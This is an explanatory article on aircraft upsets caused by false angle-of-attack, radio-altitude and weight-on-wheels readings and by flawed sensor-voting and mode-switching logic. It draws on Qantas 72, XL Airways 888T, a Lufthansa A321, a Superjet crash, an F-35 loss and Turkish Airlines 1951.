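The flaw was in the last step, where the computers accepted a fresh angle reading whatever its value. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that an aircraft could safely fly on a stored angle while manoeuvring, so it made the computers take a fresh reading before they could start another 1.2-second hold.

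The rule correctly handled a sensor that jumped to a false value and stayed there, one that drifted away, and one that produced a single spike. In the first two cases, the computers rejected the unit after one second and switched to the average of the two remaining sensors.

### The flight

Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. At 12:40:26 local time, air data unit 1 began to mix brief false values into its output. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. Over the next two minutes the crew heard at least ten stall warnings and at least seven overspeed warnings, which point to opposite problems. A message reported a fault in the motion-sensing half of unit 1, but no message identified the air data half as faulty. The captain tried the second autopilot for about 16 seconds and then flew by hand.

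At 12:42:27 the elevators moved 10 degrees nose-down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the elevators did not respond at first, and the aircraft lost 690 feet. The forces threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling, according to the ATSB. A second, weaker pitch-down followed at 12:45:08, and the captain's sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed about 50 minutes after the first drop.

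Twelve people were seriously injured. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts undone. The ATSB's interim report, *In-flight upset* (2009), puts the injury rate at 92 per cent for that group and 36 per cent for passengers wearing belts.

### Two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

The flight recorder captured a false reading of 50.625 degrees from unit 1 one second before the first pitch-down. It could not capture the exact timing of the spikes, because it stored the angle once a second and the unit sent it 16 times a second. Airbus therefore ran simulations to find a pattern that would reproduce the recorded elevator movement. This one did:

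| Time from start of first spike | Sensor 1 data | Sensor 2 data | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds: first spike starts | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| Under 1 second: first spike ends | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds: memory period ends during a second spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | about 26° |
| 1.6 seconds: second spike ends | 2.3° | 2.3° | falling slowly from 26° |
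| About 3 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | low enough for the nose-down command to stop |

The value of 26 degrees is the average of 50.6 and 2.3. Neither spike lasted a full second, so the computers did not reject the unit. The limit on the rate of change did not apply to the first value after the memory period, but it then slowed the return to the true angle. As a result, about 0.4 seconds of false data produced a nose-down command that lasted about 1.8 seconds.

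In response to the false angle, the stall protection commanded 4 degrees of elevator, and a function that counters the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack added 6 more. The ATSB notes that the combined 10 degrees was close to the most the two functions could command together. If the computed angle had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to a control law without the stall protection. With the same averaging, a spike above about 58 degrees would have crossed that limit and caused a milder drop than the one that occurred.

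Spikes got past the flight computers' filtering only when the timing was very unlucky. According to the ATSB, the recorder captured at least 42 spikes in the angle-of-attack data from unit 1, and the computers failed to filter them out on only two occasions. The same unit had produced spikes for about half an hour on a flight in September 2006 without affecting the flight path.

Having three flight control computers did not prevent the second drop. Redundancy protects against a broken computer, but all three were working and ran identical software, which contained a flawed rule for handling the spikes. Each computer has two channels that check each other. On computer 1, the channels sampled the spikes at slightly different moments and produced different results for the elevators, so the computer stopped controlling them. Computer 2 took over, applied the same rule to the same data and pitched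 the aircraft down again. After that, none of the three could operate the normal control law, and the change of law removed the stall protection.

### An altitude labelled as an angle

Investigators tested the sensor on the left side of the fuselage and found no fault. The error arose in the air data unit, after the sensor had taken its measurement.

The unit sends each quantity as a 32-bit word. Eight bits form a label that identifies the quantity, and up to 19 hold its value. The same bit represents different amounts under different labels. One bit represents 32,768 feet in an altitude word and 45 degrees in an angle-of-attack word. The bit three places lower represents 4,096 feet or 5.625 degrees. An altitude of 37,000 feet sets both of these bits, and the remaining 136 feet fall in lower bits that the recorder would not have kept. The same pattern read as an angle gives 45 + 5.625 = 50.625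 degrees, exactly the value of the spike in the recording.

The evidence of mislabelling is stronger for other quantities than for angle of attack. Eighty-eight per cent of the false Mach numbers matched the aircraft's altitude at that moment, and they changed as it descended. The first angle-of-attack spike of 50.625 degrees also matched the altitude, as did the first of 16.875 degrees, recorded at 12,492 feet, but several later spikes did not. The ATSB therefore says only that mislabelling was the probable source of the spikes. Some of the later ones may have come from old values left in memory or from a quantity that the recorder did not store.

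### Why the unit's own tests missed it

The manufacturer, now part of Northrop Grumman, had estimated that the unit's built-in tests would detect 98.5 per cent of failures in its processor module, where this fault occurred. Several tests checked related functions, but none compared the finished data word with the value it should have contained.

The unit checked that each value was in a plausible range before attaching the label. Two false Mach numbers of 1.016 were sent as valid even though the limit was 1, which indicates that the error entered after the check. An angle of 50.6 degrees would have passed anyway, since the allowed range was −40 to +90. Each word also carried a parity bit to reveal transmission errors, but the unit calculated this bit after the mix-up, so it matched the incorrect contents.

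Another test sent a dummy word and read it back, which checked the transmitters but not the accuracy of the real words. The three units compared their angles of attack only during take-off. In cruise, a further test compared the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch, but it needed motion data that the unit had already marked invalid. Even if it had run, it would only have sent a message to maintenance.

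Switching the unit off and on restored it to normal, which left engineers little evidence of the fault. They tested it after the 2006 flight, found nothing wrong and returned the aircraft to service. After the accident, investigators exposed it to vibration, heat, cold and radio interference but could not reproduce the failure.

Investigators judged that a software bug, a broken component or interference was unlikely to have triggered the failure. Another possible trigger was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip, but they could not estimate its likelihood. Such a strike can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse without permanent damage, and the unit's processor memory had no circuitry to detect and correct changed bits. There were only three known cases of the failure in more than 128 million hours of operation, but two involved this unit. The ATSB took this as a sign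 that the unit's hardware probably had a slight weakness.

### How Airbus changed the rule

As a first measure, Airbus told crews eight days after the accident to switch off both halves of an air data unit if its motion-sensing half reported a fault. A crew had done something similar in 2006, after noticing a faint, flickering fault light, and the warnings had stopped. On 27 December 2008, a different unit failed in the same way on another Qantas A330. The crew followed the new procedure and returned safely to Perth. However, the unit kept sending false motion data, so Airbus revised the instructions again.

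Airbus then removed the 1.2-second memory from the software. The new rule still averages sensors 1 and 2, but adds checks on whether the three readings agree. If a unit's reading spikes repeatedly, the software now rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. Under the old rule, each short spike restarted the test, so a unit could send dozens and stay in use. Qantas had an interim version of the new software on all its A330s by November 2009.

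The ATSB accepted that false data from any one unit would no longer affect the angle-of-attack calculation. Taking the median of the three readings would also have prevented this accident, since two were right, but it would have brought back the sideslip problem that Airbus had found in 1991. The alternatives the investigators listed included limiting how fast each reading could change and comparing the readings with the aircraft's pitch. They added that these were easier to see in hindsight, and that every extra check makes the software more complex and can introduce new errors.

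Northrop Grumman considered making the unit compare each outgoing word with its intended contents. This slowed other tasks too much in testing, so the company strengthened the dummy-word test instead.

### The A320 event of October 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots. In French investigators' early account, reported in Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025), the descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The crew diverted to Tampa, and some passengers went to hospital, according to Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft*.

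Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), one of the A320's flight control computers. Airbus's *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), a notice to airlines dated 28 November, identifies a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of ELAC running software version L104. Airbus said intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The emergency directive from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2025), lists L104 as the affected version and L103+ as the acceptable one. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall* (2025) reported that more than 6,000 aircraft needed the change before their next flight.

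Despite the scale of the recall, the cause of the JetBlue event is uncertain. In a later directive, EASA (2026) still calls the ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor", based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus. EASA was concerned that, in the worst case, a similar fault could move the elevators far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

If Airbus is right, the error arose inside the flight control computer rather than in a probe. The computer can catch a bad probe by comparing its reading with those from other probes, but corruption inside the computer can alter a value after that comparison, or alter the command itself. The elevators can then move wrongly even when every sensor is correct. Protection has to come from memory that corrects changed bits, or from a second channel that repeats the calculation and compares the results.

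Qantas 72 falls between the two. Its sensor worked correctly, but a computer corrupted the data before the flight control computers compared the readings from the three units. The flight control computers acted on the false reading even though two correct ones were available.

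## When several sensors are wrong in the same way

The median would have protected Qantas 72 because two of the three air data units were right. If one cause, such as ice or a maintenance mistake, makes two units wrong by a similar amount, comparing all three favours the false readings. Engineers call this a common-cause error. It affected an Airbus A320 in 2008, an Airbus A321 in 2014 and a Superjet 100, a Russian regional jet, in 2024. The A320 and the Superjet crashed, killing ten people in all.

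### How a wrong majority defeats a vote

Suppose the true angle of attack is 5 degrees and three sensors read 5, 10 and 11. The median is 10. A majority rule with a tolerance of two degrees keeps 10 and 11 and discards the 5. A computer that receives only the two false readings finds them one degree apart and raises no alarm. The average, 8.7, is closest to the true angle but still 3.7 degrees too high.

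When two of the three sensors are wrong, the median always lies between their false readings, however accurate the third is, just as it lies between the two accurate readings when only one sensor is wrong.

Agreement between sensors is evidence of accuracy only if they tend to fail separately. Sensors of the same design may fail together if they go through the same wash or cloud, or if the same mechanic services them. Extra sensors help only if they are not exposed to the same cause of failure.

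### XL Airways Germany 888T: a test of a protection that could not work

In November 2008 the charter airline XL Airways Germany was about to return a leased A320 to Air New Zealand. The aircraft had spent more than three weeks at Perpignan, in southern France, for maintenance and repainting. On 24 November workers rinsed dust off the fuselage. Airbus requires tape over the gaps around the angle-of-attack sensors before washing, but according to the BEA's findings, which Albright reproduces, the sensors were unprotected. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and stayed there.

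Three days later the aircraft took off with seven people on board for checks before the handover. The water froze soon after the aircraft reached 32,000 feet. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, heaters warm the outer vane of each sensor but not the inside of its body, and the ice locked the internal bearings. Both vanes stuck at about 4 degrees, their normal position in cruise. Because they stopped within two minutes of each other and at nearly the same angle, the monitoring system gave the crew no warning.

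One item on the list was a check of the angle-of-attack protection. The pilot slows the aircraft and pulls the stick back, and the computers should keep the angle below the stall angle. Under Airbus's manual for such flights, pilots do this check at 14,000 feet, after a test engineer has briefed them on the minimum speeds. The crew had no test training. A controller had also refused to let them do test manoeuvres in ordinary airspace, so they were fitting the checks in where they could. They did this one at about 3,000 feet, without calling out the minimum speeds.

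The protection acts on the measured angle, which stayed at about 4 degrees however far the nose rose. The limits on the pilots' speed scale were false as well. Lift depends on the angle of attack and on the square of the speed, so a computer can use the current speed V and angle α to estimate the speed at which the aircraft will reach a limiting angle. In simplified form, with angles measured from the angle at which the wing gives no lift,

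V_limit = V √(α / α_limit)

If α is frozen, the square root is constant and the limit falls in proportion to the speed. The BEA found this pattern in the recorded data. As the A320 slowed, the marks on the speed scale moved down and stayed below its current speed, and the crew kept waiting for a protection that did not yet seem due.

Meanwhile the automatic trim moved the stabiliser fully nose-up. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, with the nose 18.6 degrees above the horizon. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the stick forward. The aircraft rolled one way and then the other, the airspeed readings diverged, and the computers changed to direct law, a basic control law without automatic trim. A message to trim by hand appeared, but nobody reacted to it. With the stabiliser fully nose-up and the engines at high thrust, even full forward stick could not keep the nose down. It rose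 to 57 degrees and the speed fell below 40 knots. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning, just before the aircraft hit the Mediterranean, killing everyone on board.

The BEA attributed the missing protection in this accident to the blockage of sensors 1 and 2. It concluded that sensor 3 was working when the stall warning sounded, because the warning sounded close to the correct angle. Some accounts say that the computers outvoted sensor 3, which goes further than these findings. In the A320 family, the flight control computers use only sensors 1 and 2 to calculate the angle of attack while both are available. Sensor 3's correct reading could therefore set off the warning but had no part in the protection, whether or not the computers had formally rejected it.

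The crew also missed a clue that did not depend on comparing the sensors with each other. The aircraft calculates its weight both by subtracting the fuel burned from the take-off weight and by working back from the angle of attack. The frozen vanes made the second figure wrong, and the aircraft displayed a message to check the weight.

### The Lufthansa A321: protection at the wrong moment

On 5 November 2014 a Lufthansa A321 left Bilbao for Munich with 109 people on board. It had stood at the airport overnight and took off in rain. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, sensors 1 and 2 froze about eight minutes after take-off, when the outside air was −35 °C. The sensors' manufacturer later examined all three and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the freezing.

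The A321's vanes stuck at about 4.5 degrees, close to the angle on flight 888T, but the effect was the opposite. The protection starts at an angle that Airbus calls alpha prot. If the pilot holds the stick fully back, the aircraft can go up to a higher angle, alpha max. Both angles decrease as the Mach number rises. The A320 was flying slowly, so the frozen reading was far below alpha prot and the protection never started. On the A321, at Mach 0.675, alpha prot was 4.2 degrees and alpha max 5.8, so a reading that had been harmless a few minutes earlier was now above alpha prot.

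On the captain's display, the band marking the protected speeds was climbing unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate. This is a sensible response to low speed, but here it raised the Mach number, which lowered alpha prot further. He then disconnected the autopilot. With the autopilot on, the protection starts only at one degree above alpha prot, but in manual flight it starts at alpha prot itself, so it became active at once.

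When the pilot releases the stick, the protection lowers the nose until the measured angle falls to alpha prot, but a frozen reading cannot fall. The nose went from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 below, although the co-pilot pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back, and the rate of descent reached 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds, the co-pilot told the captain that the aircraft was hardly responding. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, after losing about 4,000 feet.

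Full back stick worked because it demanded alpha max, which was still above the frozen reading, but the margin was shrinking. At Mach 0.79, the captain had to hold the stick two thirds of the way back just to fly level. At a high enough Mach number, alpha max would also have dropped below 4.5 degrees, and no stick movement would have stopped the dive. Airbus warned all A320-family operators of this possibility a month later.

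A minute after the autopilot went off, the flight control computers rejected sensor 3, the only accurate one. According to the BFU, they compare each reading with the mean of all three and reject a unit whose reading is too far from it. If two sensors are frozen at f and the third correctly reads g, the mean is m = (2f + g)/3, and

|g − m| = ⅔ |g − f|

|f − m| = ⅓ |g − f|

The correct sensor is always twice as far from the mean as the frozen ones, so it crosses the threshold first. The aircraft's fault message therefore listed sensor 3. Rejecting sensor 3 did not cause the dive, since the computers were already using only sensors 1 and 2, but it misled the people trying to help.

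The crew checked the airspeed against tables of pitch and engine power and found it correct. Their handbook had no procedure for the situation, so they exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians on the ground. The technicians suggested looking up the angle-of-attack values and, if necessary, switching off air data unit 3. The crew switched it off, but nothing changed, and they switched it back on. The aircraft had also sent the three angle-of-attack values to the ground automatically. At 8:52, after studying them, the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen, and a few minutes later they suggested switching off unit 2. The crew did so at 8:59. The control law changed, the protection disappeared, and the captain could let go of the stick after almost an hour. They landed safely fifty minutes later.

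This diagnosis took longer than a crew at 3,000 feet would have. In December 2014 Airbus therefore introduced an emergency procedure in which pilots switch off two of the three air data units, and EASA made it mandatory. This removes the protection without the crew having to work out which sensors are wrong. The FAA has also required a new standard of the A320 family's elevator aileron computers that is better at detecting blocked sensors, including several at once.

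### The Superjet: two plates on the wrong sides

The Superjet has four angle-of-attack sensors. Two serve the main air data systems, which supply the captain's and first officer's displays, and two serve a reserve computer, according to Aviation Week's *Gazpromavia Superjet Crash Caused By Malfunctioning AOA Sensor*. Each sensor sits on a cover plate that sets its orientation. Mechanics have to line up the marks on the plate with a mark on the fuselage and return each plate to its original position.

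In the spring of 2024 the Russian airline Gazpromavia sent a Superjet registered RA-89049 to a plant at Lukhovitsy, southeast of Moscow, for about two months of maintenance. Mechanics replaced the two main sensors and mixed up the left and right mounting plates. Altair's *Przyczyny katastrofy SSJ100 w 2024* (2025), a Polish summary of the investigators' final report, describes a simulation in which a plate fitted inside out could still be fastened to the fuselage, but only with the sensor turned about 17 degrees one way or 7 degrees the other. A working sensor could therefore still report the wrong angle.

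An earlier flight by another Gazpromavia Superjet, RA-89029, had been a warning. Mechanics at Lukhovitsy had fitted it with the two original sensors from RA-89049, and it flew home on 6 May. AeroInside's *Gazpromavia SU95 near Moscow on Jul 12th 2024* reports that one angle-of-attack reading jumped to 7.2 degrees as the aircraft passed about 60 knots on the runway, while the other two stayed near zero. The crew received alerts at lift-off, switched the captain's instruments to the reserve computer and landed safely. The error was larger than either error recorded on RA-89049's take-off run two months later, but on RA-89029 the other two readings were correct.

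RA-89049 was already at Lukhovitsy when this happened and stayed there until July. If someone had traced the anomaly to how the sensor was mounted, the plant would have had two months to check its other installations. After the crash, Russia's aviation regulator found that an unqualified employee had supervised the work on RA-89029 and that the records of that work had gaps.

### The flight of 12 July 2024

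RA-89049 took off from Lukhovitsy for Moscow's Vnukovo airport just before 3 p.m., with two pilots and a flight attendant on board. When the aircraft reached 60 knots on the runway, the readings from its two main systems jumped to 3.8 and 4.8 degrees, FlightGlobal reported from the investigators' interim findings. The readings then rose together as the aircraft lifted off.

A false angle-of-attack reading also distorts the calculated airspeed. During the climb, an alert that the airspeeds disagreed cleared and returned about twenty times. The pilots compared their two main displays, which showed 180 and 190 knots, and decided to continue. But both displays used data from the misaligned sensors, so their similarity was little evidence that either was correct. The final report concludes that the crew thought they had an airspeed fault rather than a highly improbable error in angle of attack,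 according to FlightGlobal's *Wrongly-maintained Superjet’s behaviour misled crew before overspeed and fatal dive*.

At 5,000 feet the crew selected a speed of 230 knots, retracted the flaps fully and set the autopilot to climb. The threshold of the Superjet's angle-of-attack limiter depends on speed and flap setting, and the false reading probably crossed it once the flaps were in. The stabiliser then moved nose-down for 16 seconds, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Sukhoi Superjet 100-95LR near Apraksino*. The nose dropped from 5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 below. The first officer pulled his stick fully back, which disconnected the autopilot, and the captain took over.

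The limiter still allowed some nose-up control, but it stopped the aircraft several degrees short of the real limit. At 270 knots the wing needed a smaller angle of attack, so the captain was able to stop the descent at 4,500 feet and begin a slight climb. The autothrottle had been holding that speed, but the crew then disconnected it and set the thrust by hand. Within 30 seconds the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 308 knots.

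The overspeed protection now commanded the nose up and raised the spoilers, panels on the wing that add drag and reduce lift. The aircraft did not slow down because the thrust was still high. The loss of lift stopped the climb at 4,800 feet. The aircraft needed a larger angle of attack to hold its height, but the limiter prevented this. The spoilers also tended to push the nose up, and the limiter countered this with nose-down elevator.

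The overspeed protection was reacting to a real excess of speed, and the limiter was reacting to a false angle. Together they left the pilots without enough lift to stay up or the control to get more. The captain had concluded the speed readings were unreliable. He asked the first officer to tell air traffic control, but the first officer had not switched the radio over, and no controller heard the call. The crew never discussed the overspeed warning. They moved the thrust levers to maximum and then to idle, but neither setting helped.

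The captain held his stick fully back for the last 28 seconds while the elevators stayed 6 degrees down. The last recorded values were a speed of 365 knots, a nose-down pitch of 25 degrees and a descent of 17,000 feet per minute, according to the investigators' page on the accident, the Interstate Aviation Committee's *RRJ-95LR-100 RA-89049 12.07.2024* (2024). The aircraft hit a forest, killing all three people on board.

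The committee published its final report in July 2025. According to AeroInside's English version, the report identifies the cause as the speed and angle-of-attack protections operating simultaneously, and traces the false angles to the swapped plates. It attributes the excess speed to the crew, but explains it by their uncertainty when the aircraft was not responding as they expected, the displayed angles did not fit the speeds, and their manual had no procedure for such a failure.

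That division seems fair. The aircraft could still hold its height at 270 knots, so steadier thrust might have given the pilots more time, but they had no reason to know that the safe range was about 270 to 308 knots. The manufacturer has since added a procedure to the flight manual. Two days after the crash, it also told airlines to avoid having one mechanic replace more than one angle-of-attack sensor on the same aircraft. This makes the same mistake on two sensors less likely, though it doesn't reduce the chance of a mistake on any one of them.

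### Checking angle of attack against pitch

The reserve computer was not the only source of a better value on RA-89049. An aircraft's pitch θ is the angle of its nose above the horizon, and its flight path angle γ is the angle at which it climbs or descends. With the wings level and the air still,

α = θ − γ

where sin γ is the vertical speed divided by the true airspeed. In level flight γ is zero, so the angle of attack equals the pitch. The computers get pitch from gyroscopes, which do not depend on the vanes.

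The Superjet was flying level at 5,000 feet with a pitch of 5 to 6 degrees, so its angle of attack was also about 5 to 6 degrees. The main systems gave 10 to 11.5 and 11 to 13.5. Both were at least 4 degrees too high, although they roughly agreed with each other. The same calculation exposes the error on the other two flights:

| Flight and moment | Pitch | Flight path | Implied angle of attack | Sensors 1 and 2 |
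|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superjet, 60 knots on the runway | 0° | 0° | 0° | 3.8° and 4.8° |
| Superjet, level at 5,000 feet | 5° to 6° | 0° | 5° to 6° | 10° to 11.5° and 11° to 13.5° |
| XL Airways 888T, first stall warning | 18.6° | about −1.4° | about 20° | about 4°, frozen |
| Lufthansa A321, descending at 4,000 feet per minute | −3.5° | about −5° | 1° to 2° | about 4.5°, frozen |

The flight path on 888T is calculated from a loss of 30 feet in the seven seconds before the warning, at a little over 100 knots. The figure for the A321 assumes a true airspeed of about 430 knots, estimated from its Mach number. The readings for 888T are angles at the vanes. The fuselage bends the airflow, so these angles differ somewhat from the angle of the whole aircraft, but this cannot explain a gap of 16 degrees.

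Updrafts, turns and false airspeed readings can all make this check less accurate. At 200 knots, an updraft of 2 metres per second adds about one degree to the true angle of attack without changing the pitch. In a turn, the angle of attack is larger than the formula gives, roughly by a factor of 1/cos φ for a bank angle φ, or 15 per cent at 30 degrees of bank. A false airspeed also changes the calculated γ, but only slightly near level flight. In a climb of 1,000 feet per minute, a reading of 200 knots when the aircraft is flying at 180 changes γ by 0.3 degrees. Averaging over several seconds would remove the effect of most gusts without hiding an error like the Superjet's, whose readings were too high for minutes.

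A simpler test is to check whether a vane has stopped moving while the aircraft manoeuvres. This would have caught the fault on the two Airbuses, where the readings stayed constant as speed and pitch changed, but not on the Superjet, where the false readings rose and fell with the elevator as true ones would. Detecting a constant offset shared by both main sensors requires comparing their readings with an independent quantity such as pitch, or with an estimate of the angle of attack based on the aircraft's weight and speed.

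Pilots would find it hard to do this arithmetic in flight. The BEA notes in its report on 888T that pilots do not fly by angle of attack. The Superjet crew did remark on the high angles, but they were also dealing with speed alerts and an aircraft that would not climb. A computer could have made the comparison on the runway at 60 knots, when the mismatches were 3.8 and 4.8 degrees and the crew could still have braked.

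## False readings that select the wrong flight mode or engine thrust

MCAS and the Airbus stall protection both start when the measured angle of attack crosses a threshold. Much other aircraft automation similarly uses sensor readings to switch between rules for different situations, such as being on the ground or about to land. A false reading can therefore make the automation apply a rule meant for another situation. This happened to an F-35 fighter in Alaska in 2025, a Turkish Airlines 737 at Amsterdam in 2009 and an MD-83 airliner over Mali in 2014. The two airliner crashes killed 125 people.

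Aircraft need different rules, or modes, because the right action depends on the situation. Closing the throttles is correct a few feet above the runway and dangerous at 1,000 feet. A computer with modes works in two steps. It uses the sensor readings y to choose a mode m, and then applies that mode's rule to produce a command u:

m = g(y)

u = f_m(y)

Even a small error in a sensor reading can have a large effect if it changes the flight mode. Once the reading crosses the threshold for the change, the size of the error hardly matters, whereas the effect of an error that leaves the mode unchanged usually depends on its size. The 737's autothrottle closes the throttles for landing when the measured height is below 27 feet, so at Amsterdam a reading of 26 feet would have done the same harm as the actual reading of −8 feet.

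Designers usually require several conditions before a mode can change. An extra condition helps only if it would be false when the change is dangerous.

### An F-35 under its ground control law in the air

On 28 January 2025 an F-35A took off from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska with water in the hydraulic fluid of its landing gear. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Contaminated Hydraulic Fluid, Ice Led to Fiery F-35 Crash in Alaska* reports that investigators found the fluid was about 30 per cent water. The jet had spent 40 minutes on the ground at about −18 °C while the other aircraft in its group dealt with minor faults, which gave the fluid in the nose gear time to freeze. The weight-on-wheels sensors indicate flight only if the gear's shock absorbers extend after lift-off.

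After take-off the nose gear did not retract properly. When the pilot extended it again, the wheel pointed to the left. He and his wingman circled at 9,500 feet for about 50 minutes while he talked to the flying supervisor in the control tower. The supervisor set up a conference call with engineers from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer. They worried that the jet might roll over or run off the runway if it landed on a crooked wheel. They decided to try to straighten the wheel with a touch-and-go, in which an aircraft touches the runway and takes off again without stopping.

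The pilot tried this at 12:18 p.m., but the wheel stayed crooked. The group suggested a second, faster attempt. By then ice was also keeping the right main strut from extending fully, and when the jet touched down again at 12:48, the left main strut had the same problem.

An F-35 was flying at more than 250 miles per hour when all its valid weight-on-wheels sensors indicated that it was on the ground, according to the 354th Fighter Wing's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash*. The flight control computers switched to the control law for the ground, and the jet oscillated and did not follow the pilot's commands. He ejected 372 feet above the runway and had minor injuries. The empty aircraft climbed to 3,205 feet, stalled and crashed on the airfield, a loss of $196.5 million.

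The switching rule gave some protection, because the computers kept the flight control law while the left main gear still indicated flight, even if the other two struts were frozen. But all three struts contained contaminated fluid and were exposed to the same cold, so this was another common-cause error. The touch-and-goes probably made the problem worse, because each one compressed the struts, which then had to extend again against the ice.

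The investigators praised the pilot and his advisers for how they handled an unforeseen fault. They also noted that Lockheed Martin had warned in an April 2024 notice that the weight-on-wheels sensors could cause control problems, particularly in extreme cold. With that information, the people on the call could have recommended a full-stop landing or a controlled ejection. A full stop was risky because of the crooked wheel, but the aircraft would have stayed on the ground, where the sensors' reading and the ground control law would have been correct.

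Nine days later a second F-35 at the base had the same fault and landed normally. Its pilot did not notice that the nose wheel was crooked. That aircraft had spent less time outside, and the weather was warmer, so its main struts may have contained less ice, but the landing suggests that the crooked wheel was less dangerous than the group on the call had feared.

The water probably got in on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the squadron left its fluid barrels unlocked and did not supervise the filling of its servicing cart. The pump on top of the barrels also lacked a sealant that would have kept water out.

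### Turkish Airlines 1951: throttles closed for landing at 2,000 feet

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) found that a false reading from the left radio altimeter led the autothrottle to reduce the engines to idle much too early.

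The 737 has two radio altimeters. The autothrottle used the left one and would switch to the right one only if the left one flagged its data as faulty. On flight 1951, the left altimeter began giving false readings at about 400 feet after take-off from Istanbul. During the approach it gave a height of −8 feet and flagged this as valid. The first officer was flying with the right autopilot, which used the right altimeter, whose readings were correct.

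Just before touchdown, the autothrottle normally enters a mode called "retard flare", in which it pulls the thrust levers back to idle while the autopilot raises the nose. Four conditions have to be true:

1. The radio height is below 27 feet.
2. The flaps are extended beyond 12.5 degrees.
3. The autothrottle is in a mode that controls speed.
4. The aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to capture one.

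The last three conditions can all be true for minutes during an ordinary approach. Only the radio height distinguishes an aircraft about to touch down from one still miles from the runway, so in practice the decision depended on a single altimeter.

The error had been present since Istanbul, but the other conditions kept the mode from starting. At 2,000 feet the last obstacle was that the autopilot was holding altitude. The crew then selected a descent of 1,400 feet per minute, which was a normal thing to do at that point, and the throttles closed:

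| Local time | Height | Airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10:24:23 | 2,000 feet | 168 knots | The crew select the descent and the thrust levers move to idle |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 feet | 169 knots | The aircraft reaches the glide path, the sloping radio beam that leads to the runway |
| 10:25:10 | 900 feet | 158 knots | The crew select the landing flap setting |
| 10:25:23 | 750 feet | 144 knots | The speed drops below the selected value |
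| 10:25:47 | 460 feet | 107 knots | The stick shaker warns of a stall |
| 10:25:56 | About 350 feet | not stated | A pilot pushes the thrust levers fully forward |
| 10:26:02 | Ground | not stated | The recording ends |

The autothrottle was in its landing mode and kept the engines at idle, while the autopilot continued the approach and kept the aircraft on the glide path. To produce the same lift at 107 knots as at 144, a wing needs a lift coefficient (144/107)² ≈ 1.8 times as large. The lift coefficient rises with the angle of attack, so the autopilot kept raising the nose, which was 11 or 12 degrees above the horizon by the time of the stall warning.

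### Why three pilots missed the falling speed

The crew knew the altimeter was faulty. While they were still above 8,000 feet, its false height reading set off a warning that the landing gear was not down, and the captain remarked "radio altimeter". About 13 seconds after the thrust levers moved to idle, the safety pilot, a third pilot who was observing the flight, pointed out the fault, and the captain confirmed it. But their manuals did not explain how a faulty left altimeter would affect the other automatic systems. The Board concluded the crew could not have known that the autothrottle was using the false height.

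The aircraft's approach to the runway also hid the change. Air traffic control had turned it in so close to the airport that it was about 170 feet above the glide path, although under the controllers' own rules, it should have approached the glide path from below. The aircraft had to descend and slow to reach the glide path, so the pilots would have expected idle thrust. Only a small label, RETARD, showed that the autothrottle would not add power afterwards.

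The speed was still visible on both main displays, and at 126 knots the frame around it changed colour and began to flash. The pilots were working through the landing checklist. In such poor visibility, the airline's rules required them to finish it by 1,000 feet or abandon the landing. The captain was also instructing the first officer, who was new to the airline and flying under supervision. Just before the warning, the safety pilot was passing a message to the cabin crew. The Board listed the pilots' failure to watch speed and pitch among the causes, along with the faulty altimeter.

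*Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), a study for the Board, classifies the accident as an automation surprise, in which automation does something its operators did not expect. This describes the reduction in thrust better than it describes the last 24 seconds before the stall warning, when the displays clearly showed that the aircraft was too slow.

When the stick shaker started, the first officer pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward. The captain took control, which probably interrupted him, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle, as it does in this mode whenever a pilot stops pushing. One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle three seconds after the warning began, but nobody moved the levers for another six seconds. By then the aircraft had stalled, and the engines needed almost four seconds to reach full thrust. The Board noted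 that the aircraft would have kept flying normally if the crew had carried out the full recovery procedure as soon as the warning started.

### Earlier false heights on the 737

Turkish Airlines had complained to Boeing about false radio heights since 2001. The airline suspected that moisture was corroding the antennas, so it fitted seals, but the false heights continued. The altimeter's manufacturer told the Dutch Safety Board that signal leakage between the antennas could produce a reading of −8 feet. The investigators found no definite cause, and the left altimeter's computer passed its self-test after the crash.

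Data from the accident aircraft contained 148 false heights in 1,143 flights over ten months, but pilots had reported only a few of them. The throttles had closed early in the same way on the two days before the crash. Both crews disconnected the autothrottle, landed safely and wrote nothing in the aircraft's log, because the fault had not come back on the return flight or they could not reproduce it on the ground.

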